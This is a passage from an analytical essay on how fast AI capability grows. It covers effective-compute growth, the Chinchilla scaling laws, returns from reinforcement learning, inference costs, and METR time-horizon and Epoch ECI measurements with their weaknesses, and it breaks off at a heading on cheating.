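They round this down to 10x a year. The figure describes resources, and what those resources buy in capability is a separate question.

The factors' growth rates multiply together, so their contributions are easier to compare as doublings, which can be added. A factor's share is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the logarithm of the total growth rate. For calculations per dollar, the share is log 1.5 / log 11.25, or about 17 percent.

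| Factor | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per dollar | 1.5x | 0.585 | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5x | 1.322 | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3x | 1.585 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25x | 3.492 | 100% |

Spending and algorithms account for about 83 percent of the growth, but the popular claim about chips, cloud computing and data leaves out both. The calculation includes cloud computing only as part of spending on hardware. It excludes the amount of data, although better selection of data can count as an improvement in algorithms.

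A defender of the claim could reasonably count the number of chips, as well as their quality, under "chips." Hardware and spending together would then account for 55 percent. But the number of chips grows because companies pay for them, and it would grow more slowly if budgets did. The claim would also still omit algorithms, the largest single factor.

The combined growth rate also depends on which computing power one measures. New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Multiplied by 3x a year for better algorithms, that gives 7.5x. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year since 2020, which gives 15x. Over ten years, the higher rate would produce about a thousand times as much effective compute as the lower one.

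Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance partly because training runs last longer. Pilz and colleagues find that the performance of the largest company-owned systems grew 3.0x a year, measured in the fastest number format each system supports, while the length of the largest runs grew 1.4x a year. The product, 4.2x a year, matches an earlier estimate of the growth in training compute from 2018 to 2024. But if runs kept getting longer at this rate, they would last 16 months by 2030, which is likely too long to be worthwhile. Once runs stopped getting longer, companies would have to scale up their supercomputers even faster to maintain the trend.

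### How fast algorithms improve

The 3x rate for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4x. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3x from the falling price of running models. It included only models that anyone can download, to limit the effects of competition on prices, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

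The three figures agree less closely than they seem to, because they measure different things. Epoch AI's figure is for the cost of training a model, while *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of using one. A method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train. Amodei's figure is an informed guess.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher estimate, about 6x a year. It places many models on a single scale of capability, even if they took different tests, and then compares their training compute. It checks the estimate by looking directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and for models that scored higher with about the same compute (within a factor of 1.4). The table shows how each estimate of training efficiency would change the overall result if the other two factors stayed the same.

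| Estimate | Algorithms per year | Effective compute per year | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8x | 11x | 44% |
| Genewein and colleagues | 3x | 11x | 45% |
| Amodei | 4x | 15x | 51% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 22x | 58% |

All these calculations treat algorithms and spending as independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) challenges that assumption. It starts from an estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tries to find out which inventions were responsible.

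Researchers took a small transformer and removed or replaced one modern component at a time, measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made a difference of less than 2x in compute. Because the gains overlapped, multiplying the individual results gave an expected combined gain of 21.7x over an older design, but the measured gain was 7.9x. Even counting inventions they did not test, the researchers could explain a gain of less than 100x for small models.

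They then compared models of different sizes. Before the transformer, developers often used a network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token after another. To reach a fairly high prediction error, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach a lower error, which takes more compute, it needed 29 times less. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute used. Most later improvements to the transformer gave about the same benefit at every model size they tested.

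A second improvement also helps more at large scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of their extra compute for larger models, but in 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the switch to transformers together account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

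If they are right, a measured rate of algorithmic progress depends partly on which older architecture is used as the baseline. If nobody improved the transformer for five years while budgets kept growing, each year's largest model would show a bigger efficiency gain over an LSTM, but none over the first transformer.

This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues, who attribute the gains mainly to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues have the advantage of controlled experiments, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of commercial systems. They also left out better data and several other possible improvements because the estimates were too uncertain. Their reconstruction ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major part of training language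 models.

Their results still make it risky to project each factor separately. If spending on hardware stopped growing, multiplying the other two factors would give 1.5 × 3, or 4.5x growth in effective compute a year. But if much of the measured gain from algorithms came from using them at ever larger scale, the algorithmic factor of 3 would shrink too, and effective compute would grow by less than 4.5x a year.

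## Working out how much capability the added resources buy

Ten times as much effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable. Researchers best understand how added compute changes one narrow quantity, the loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next token of a text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means that *p* was typically about 14 percent.

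### The scaling law of 2022

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data and compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the best-known example:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of training.
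- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the irreducible error, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from limited training data.
- A and B are constants that set how large these two errors are.
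- α and β are exponents that set how fast they shrink.

The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. More resources can remove only the error above E, called the reducible error.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with ten times the compute must divide the increase between model size and data. With the published exponents, the best split is about 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. The size error then shrinks to 2.8^−0.34 of its old value and the data error to 3.5^−0.28, both about 0.70. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30 percent of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 90 times the compute.

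Later work revised these numbers. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. Their values differed, mainly because the original fitting program had stopped too early, as the DeepMind researchers confirmed. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a large model, while DeepMind's two other methods and the new fit all give about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but that the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

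*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) fitted the same formula to two newer collections of training runs. The last column below follows from each pair of exponents.

| Fit | α | β | Reducible error removed by 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 34% |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 25% |
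| Videau and colleagues, their own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 31% |

The corrections matter for planning a training run, but they barely change how much error added compute removes. The size of the irreducible error, E, is much less certain, so these fits can't yet show how close the best models are to it. Videau and colleagues also tried a formula with one more exponent, which better predicted the runs that used the most compute. On the Farseer runs, it lowered the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03. They don't conclude from this that language is almost perfectly predictable, because none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off. With their formula, ten times the compute removes only 15 to 21 percent of the reducible error, but the reducible error is larger.

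### Why size and data have to grow together

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this advice partly to OpenAI's use of the same training schedule for every run. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found a different cause. OpenAI had left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model, and most of its models were small. Changing how parameters were counted was enough to reproduce both teams' results, but changing the schedule was not.

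DeepMind tested its own advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table uses Chinchilla as the starting point and the values from Besiroglu and colleagues to estimate how models with other parameter and token counts would have performed.

| Change | Compute | Reducible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10x parameters | 10x | −29% |
| 10x data | 10x | −27% |
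| 3.2x of each | 10x | −34% |
| 1,000x parameters | 1,000x | −47% |
| 1,000x data | 1,000x | −44% |
| 32x of each | 1,000x | −71% |
| 2x data, half the parameters | 1x | +3% |

A lopsided increase in resources wastes little when it is tenfold but a lot when it is a thousandfold. Adding parameters alone can remove at most 52 percent of the reducible error, however large the model becomes, because the rest comes from the limited data. In the last row, a developer has twice as much text but no more compute. Training on all of the text within the same budget requires halving the size of the model, and the resulting model is slightly worse.

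Data therefore complements compute rather than multiplying progress by itself. The formula probably understates this, because it treats an extra token as equally useful to a small model and a large one. Videau and colleagues found in their runs that raising size and data together lowered the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. Compute is thus more useful to a developer who also has data, but this does not increase the supply of data.

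The half-size model in the last row also shows why developers overtrain small models. It has 3 percent more reducible error but costs about half as much to run, which is a good trade if millions of people will use it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget.

### Two readings of the same curve

Whether these returns are disappointing depends on how we convert error into capability. The next table uses the 2022 exponents and sets the starting reducible error at 100.

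| Compute | Reducible error | Points removed by the last tenfold increase | Number of 30% cuts | 100 ÷ reducible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100 | – | 0 | 1.0 |
| 10x | 70 | 30 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 100x | 49 | 21 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000x | 35 | 15 | 3 | 2.9 |

Suppose compute grows tenfold in each period. Progress across the same models slows down if we count the points of error removed, is linear if we count the cuts in error, and is exponential if we measure one divided by the remaining error, though that grows only 1.4x per period.

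On the pessimistic reading, exponential growth in inputs produces linear gains in capability at best. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum post by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, applies this view to data, arguing that if developers have already used a tenth of all books and web pages, the other nine tenths can bring only a small improvement. One reader replied that a scaling law describes one algorithm, and that people learn from far less text than language models do, so better algorithms must be possible. That is a fair answer to a claim about permanent limits, but effective compute already includes the usual yearly improvement in algorithms, so escaping diminishing returns would take an unusually good new algorithm.

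On this reading, progress also slows when growth in spending slows. Effective compute growing 11.25x a year amounts to 1.05 tenfold increases a year. If hardware spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow 4.5x a year, or 0.65 tenfold increases, and progress would remain linear but at about 62 percent of its former pace.

On an optimistic reading, a small drop in error can make the difference between failing a task and doing it. Chinchilla used about as much training compute as Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla's error was only 3.5 percent lower on one large collection of web text, yet it scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. The average error was a poor guide to which abilities would improve. Anatomy rose from 56 to 70 percent, while machine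 learning stayed at 41 and college mathematics fell from 37 to 32.

Small differences in accuracy per step can make a large difference on long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it will do so 90 percent of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point per step has made a tool that usually failed reliable enough to succeed on most tasks, and its commercial value may rise much more than either figure. This arithmetic assumes that one mistake ruins the task and that mistakes are independent. A system that can notice and correct its errors would gain less from greater accuracy, since it would already have been finishing more of its tasks.

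A system's value can also rise more slowly than its score. A spelling checker that is 99.9 percent accurate is worth little more to most writers than one that is 99.8 percent accurate. The optimistic reading therefore needs evidence that many valuable tasks remain just beyond what current systems can do.

Genewein and colleagues leave open which reading is correct. They write that exponential growth in effective compute may bring "linear or exponential growth in frontier AI capabilities, or anything in-between", and add that scaling laws have predicted improvement well over limited ranges but sometimes break down. They are right to leave the question open, because scaling laws predict fairly reliably how prediction error changes with compute, but no similar law relates prediction error to useful work.

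### Returns to reinforcement learning

The 2022 law covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 developers were also spending heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on its predecessor, o1.

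Such jumps were practical because reinforcement learning started out using so little compute. To train its R1-Zero model, the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase in that amount would have raised total training compute by about a third. Another tenfold increase would have more than tripled the new total.

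Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems. The share of new problems it solved followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)

- R is the share of problems the model solves.
- R₀ is the share it solved before reinforcement learning.
- R_max is the ceiling.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
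- C_mid is the compute that produces half of the possible gain.
- s is the steepness of the curve, about 2 for their best method.

With s = 2, a developer who uses a tenth of C_mid gets 1 percent of the possible gain, and one who uses ten times C_mid gets 99 percent. Almost all of the gain therefore comes within a hundredfold range of compute, and adding compute to the same model beyond that range improves it very little. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly forecast the result at 100,000, though this tested the forecast over only one doubling of compute.

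Some changes can raise the ceiling, however. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent with one training method. Longer reasoning slowed the early gains but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that models with a lower pretraining loss did better after reinforcement learning, especially when developers used a lot of it. The returns from reinforcement learning therefore depend on how good the pretrained model is, so the older scaling law still matters.

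It is also unclear how widely the gains spread. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Training also tended to raise the share of problems a model solved on the first attempt while lowering the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On average, the Qwen model used 2.7 different strategies per question after training, down from 3.2.

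But reinforcement learning does more than narrow a model's habits. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original model. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on the first attempt and from 34 to 51 percent within 1,024 attempts. These are fairly small models, and training on a wider mix of tasks might spread the gains to more tasks. Still, a higher mathematics score after reinforcement learning is weak evidence that a model has become more general.

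### Returns to longer reasoning

A developer can also improve results without further training by letting the model produce more reasoning tokens for each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two methods using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. He estimated that matching the gain from 100 times as much run-time compute typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute.

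Ord concludes that scaling up reinforcement learning further will soon become impractical, and that most further gains from this approach will require models to reason for longer. A company pays for training once, but it pays for reasoning every time someone uses the model. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens per answer, each answer costs roughly 100 times as much, and spreading the training cost over more customers does not change that.

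Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. Both points are sound, but falling costs don't contradict Ord's estimate, because he is describing what it takes to reach a new level and the falling costs are for levels already reached.

### The price of old and new abilities

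*The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell about 5 to 10x a year, while the price of running frontier models rose 3 to 18x a year because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, a test that costs $100 to run on today's best model might cost $10 to $20 next year on a model with the same score, and $300 to $1,800 on next year's best model.

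Only part of the fall in price comes from better technology. Better algorithms contribute about 3x a year and cheaper hardware about 1.3x, for a combined 4x or so, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The rest of a 5 to 10x fall would have to come from other causes, such as competition between sellers. The estimate for algorithms is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 1.5x to 6.8x on a test of graduate-level science questions, and it depends strongly on which score is being matched.

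A record benchmark score can come from a better method or from paying for more computation, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Comparing models at the same cost per task would show how much of the gain remains without the extra spending. That comparison would still miss abilities that models have only at a higher cost, so it is better to report the score and the cost together.

Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the cost of computation for a fixed task fell 4x a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. Such a fall would spread today's abilities very widely even if the best models stopped improving. But they warn that it would help less where people need the newest model. A company defending its network against attackers who use frontier models can't rely on last year's model just because it has become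 cheap.

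## Telling linear, exponential and S-shaped progress apart

Scaling laws and falling prices show what can be achieved with a given amount of resources, but not how much the best models have improved from year to year. Assessing that improvement requires measurements of their ability over time and a way to decide whether those measurements follow a linear, exponential or S-shaped curve.

1. Choose a quantity with a meaningful unit, such as hours of skilled work. The share of questions answered correctly is a poor choice because it cannot exceed 100 percent, so its graph has to flatten whatever happens to the models.
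2. Plot the record on plain axes, then on a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications. Linear growth is a straight line on plain axes and exponential growth is a straight line on the logarithmic one. If the line still bends upwards on the logarithmic axis, growth is faster than exponential.
3. Fit rival curves to the earlier part of the record.
4. Use each curve to predict the later part. A flexible curve can match old data closely and still forecast badly.
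5. Check whether the best models have reached the test's ceiling, where it can no longer tell a good model from a better one.

The record should also include only models that were the best available when they were released. *tdko's Shortform* notes that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39 minutes on a test where OpenAI's o3 had already reached about 90. Including every release would mix the progress of the best models with the gap between companies.

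AI progress looks explosive on one measure and gradual on another, even though the two cover many of the same models. The 50% time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. Over the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, rose from 125.8 to 150.0, or about 10 points a year.

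### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that range from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR times paid professionals on many of the tasks and estimates how long the others would take. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail.

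The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the probability that the model completes the task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.
- β is the steepness, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

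For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The formula gives it an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a 70-minute task and a 40 percent chance at a 24-hour one.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, so it isn't 50% on every one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

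### How Epoch AI calculates the ECI

The ECI uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining 1,324 of their scores on 38 benchmarks. Those scores cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. If a model does well on a benchmark where most others do badly, its estimated capability goes up, and if weak models do well on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty goes down. A computer adjusts all the estimates together until they best match the scores.

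Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. A model with C equal to D should score 50 percent.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that point.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The ECI scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model that scores 150 is not 15 percent more capable than one that scores 130.

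### One steady rise, three shapes

The odds of success are the number of successes for each failure, so a score of 80 percent means odds of 4. In Epoch AI's formula, the odds equal e^(α(C − D)). Each extra point of ECI therefore multiplies the odds by e^α, however capable the model already is.

For example, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21 for the ARC-AGI benchmark, an earlier relative of ARC-AGI-3. The table shows what the formula predicts for a series of hypothetical models that gain exactly 10 points a year.

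| Year | ECI | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0.014 | 1% |
| 1 | 135 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 2 | 145 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 3 | 155 | 7.5 | 88% |
| 4 | 165 | 61 | 98% |

The ECI rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially by a factor of 8.2 a year, and the score follows an S-curve. All three columns describe the same models. Someone who plotted only the score might report a breakthrough in years 2 and 3 and a stall in year 4.

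METR's formula has the same structure. It gives the odds of success as (h/t)^β, so doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds on every task by 2^β, or about 1.5 for Opus 4.6. Adding a fixed amount to ECI and multiplying the horizon by a fixed factor both multiply the odds by a constant, so a straight line on a graph of ECI can correspond to exponential growth in the horizon.

This holds for real models. The table shows how much of the total rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had occurred by the release of each of two models in between, with capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

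| Model | Time elapsed | Rise in minutes of horizon | Rise in doublings of horizon | Rise in capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 81% | 27% | 69% | 59% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 87% | 56% | 86% | 87% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The capability score tracks the number of doublings in the time horizon much more closely than it tracks the horizon in minutes. Across models with both measurements, the score accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. At the ECI's launch, Epoch AI estimated that one doubling of the horizon corresponded to roughly 5 points on the index.

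*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that the two graphs show the same thing on different vertical axes, and that neither axis measures capability itself. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If horizon length measured capability, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5.

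The essay also suggests that horizons grow exponentially because the time people need for a task rises steeply with its difficulty. A slightly harder problem can take several times as long. A model that improves by equal steps of difficulty would then pass tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, so its horizon would grow exponentially even if its progress in difficulty were linear.

Epoch AI describes its ECI scale as linear, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay objects that this depends on the choice of formula. Other curves with a similar shape could fit the benchmark scores about as well but would space the models differently. The order of the models would hardly change, so the ECI is more reliable for ranking models than for comparing the sizes of their gains.

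A model that handles tasks twice as long is not necessarily worth twice as much, although a defender of the exponential can argue that it may be, because employers pay for labour by the hour. In a reply to misreadings of the original METR study, one of that study's main authors warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, since the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix (METR, 2026). He also cites an OpenAI test based on paid freelance programming jobs, in which the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it.

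Whether progress is exponential therefore depends on how it is measured, and people who call it exponential should name the measure. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially, but this does not show that intelligence has, because no one has found a unit for measuring intelligence.

### Fitting rival curves

In this worked example of how to choose between the shapes, a linear, an exponential and an S-shaped curve all pass through the same two time horizons, 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 713 days later. The S-curve has an assumed ceiling of 40 hours. The last column gives the horizons METR later measured.

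| Model | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 73 min | 115 min | 113 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 82 min | 178 min | 171 min | 320 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 87 min | 238 min | 224 min | 719 min |

The linear forecast is much too low, by a factor of eight for Opus 4.6. The simplest hyperbolic curve through the same two points is too high, reaching infinity in April 2025. The exponential forecast is the closest, but it is too low every time. For GPT-5, it falls just below METR's 95 percent interval of 117 to 480 minutes. For Opus 4.5, the interval starts at 170 minutes and just includes the forecast.

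METR's own comparison, which used all the record-setting models from 2019 to March 2025, also favoured an exponential curve over a linear or hyperbolic one. We can confidently reject the linear curve, because the time horizon grew by several orders of magnitude and no plausible error in measuring one model could make that growth linear.

The S-curve is much harder to reject. All its forecasts are within 6 percent of the exponential ones, even though it assumes that progress will stop at 40 hours. METR does not fit S-curves because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and until growth slows, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to publish a ceiling, but they are not evidence that progress has no ceiling.

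Forecasters have underestimated progress, and the exponential in the table was also too low. On 14 January 2026, a researcher who later joined METR published predictions for the year. The next month, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she judged her software engineering predictions much too conservative. Such an underestimate can mean that growth has sped up, or only that one model landed above an unchanged trend.

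### Whether growth has sped up

METR has calculated the doubling time of the horizon for models released since different dates, first with its original 170 tasks and again in January 2026 with the enlarged suite.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged suite | Growth per year, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
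| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

With either set of tasks, growth is faster when the starting date is later. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the new figures, gives a more cautious estimate of the recent rate: about 10x a year, up from about 3x before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

The rates depend on which tasks METR includes. Changing the suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 percent, which cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The rates also depend on the starting date. The March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 had almost the same horizon, 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so a trend that begins in 2024 leaves out a period of almost no growth.

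*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a change of pace in the capability scores by fitting two straight lines that meet at the date that best matched the data, April 2024. The best models' scores rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, 1.95 times as fast. On today's ECI scale, this is a change from roughly 8 points a year to 16.

The result fell just short of the twofold increase that the researchers had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they ran the method on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average. Epoch AI adds that a real acceleration might be gradual, which a method that looks for a single break is not designed to find.

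The forum essay on vertical axes argues that two records that both speed up in 2024 may share a flaw, so they may not confirm each other. Around that time, developers introduced many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The new reasoning models were strong in these areas, and the newer benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's suite also combines different kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single software actions, while the longer ones require many correct actions in a row, which magnifies small gains in accuracy. Models moved from the short tasks to the long ones at about the time their measured progress sped up.

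The essay calls its evidence far from conclusive. WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow slope, did not show the acceleration, which supports the essay's argument. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) counts against it, because it found short doubling times of two to six months in other fields (science questions, mathematics contests and software). Measured progress has probably been faster since 2024, but the size of the change is uncertain.

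One change of pace around 2024 is too little evidence to establish hyperbolic growth, because growth can speed up once and still be exponential. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same criticism of the record as a whole. METR's author accepts that there is a good argument for eventual faster-than-exponential growth, since an AGI might have no limit on the length of tasks it can do. But he notes that the data provide little evidence of how strong this effect would be, and that one well-known forecasting model's date for fully automated coding varies between 2028 and 2050 depending on the strength assumed.

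Newer releases have not settled the question because the tests are too easy to measure them reliably. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, that was still the latest update logged as of 6 October.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different test, which measures what the model can do without first writing out its reasoning. It estimates that Astra's 50% horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Earlier in the year, using data up to April, the same researchers' median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so Astra seems to be years ahead of that trend. However, Astra came close to the ceiling of this test too, and its horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

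### Too few long tasks

A strong model's time horizon depends on the longest tasks, but only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR measured human times for 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The shortage makes the intervals wide and the results sensitive to changes in a few tasks. Leaving out the 34 tasks that METR has made public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 percent, to just over seven hours, while most models' horizons change by only 5 to 10 percent. Training on the public tasks could produce such a gap, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the model is good at the few public tasks that involve optimising a program.

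*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best models of 2025 fell. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar material, even by accident. A few tasks can also affect the score a lot. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

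In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, METR concedes that the lack of long tasks is a "real problem" and that Opus 4.6's horizon is beyond what the suite can measure accurately. It defends comparisons between models, arguing that they all take the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would inflate every model's results.

### Errors in the human times

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. The professionals it pays to do the tasks have about five years' experience on average, and METR's author accepts that top engineers would be faster. The paid professionals start without knowing the code, so METR compares them with new employees or freelancers.

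These objections are strong reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work, but they matter less for the trend. If every task really took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the percentage error grew or shrank with task length. That could have happened, since METR mostly measured the short tasks and estimated the long ones, and a METR author says a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

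Random errors can also inflate the highest results. METR calculates that 80 percent of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely than others to be too high. A rough correction for this lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR tried about a dozen alternatives to its formula, and the estimates for Opus 4.6 at the 50 percent level differed by a factor of about 1.5. At one doubling every five months, that equals about three months of progress. This is a large error when comparing two new models, but it has little effect on measurements of growth since 2019.

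### Cheating

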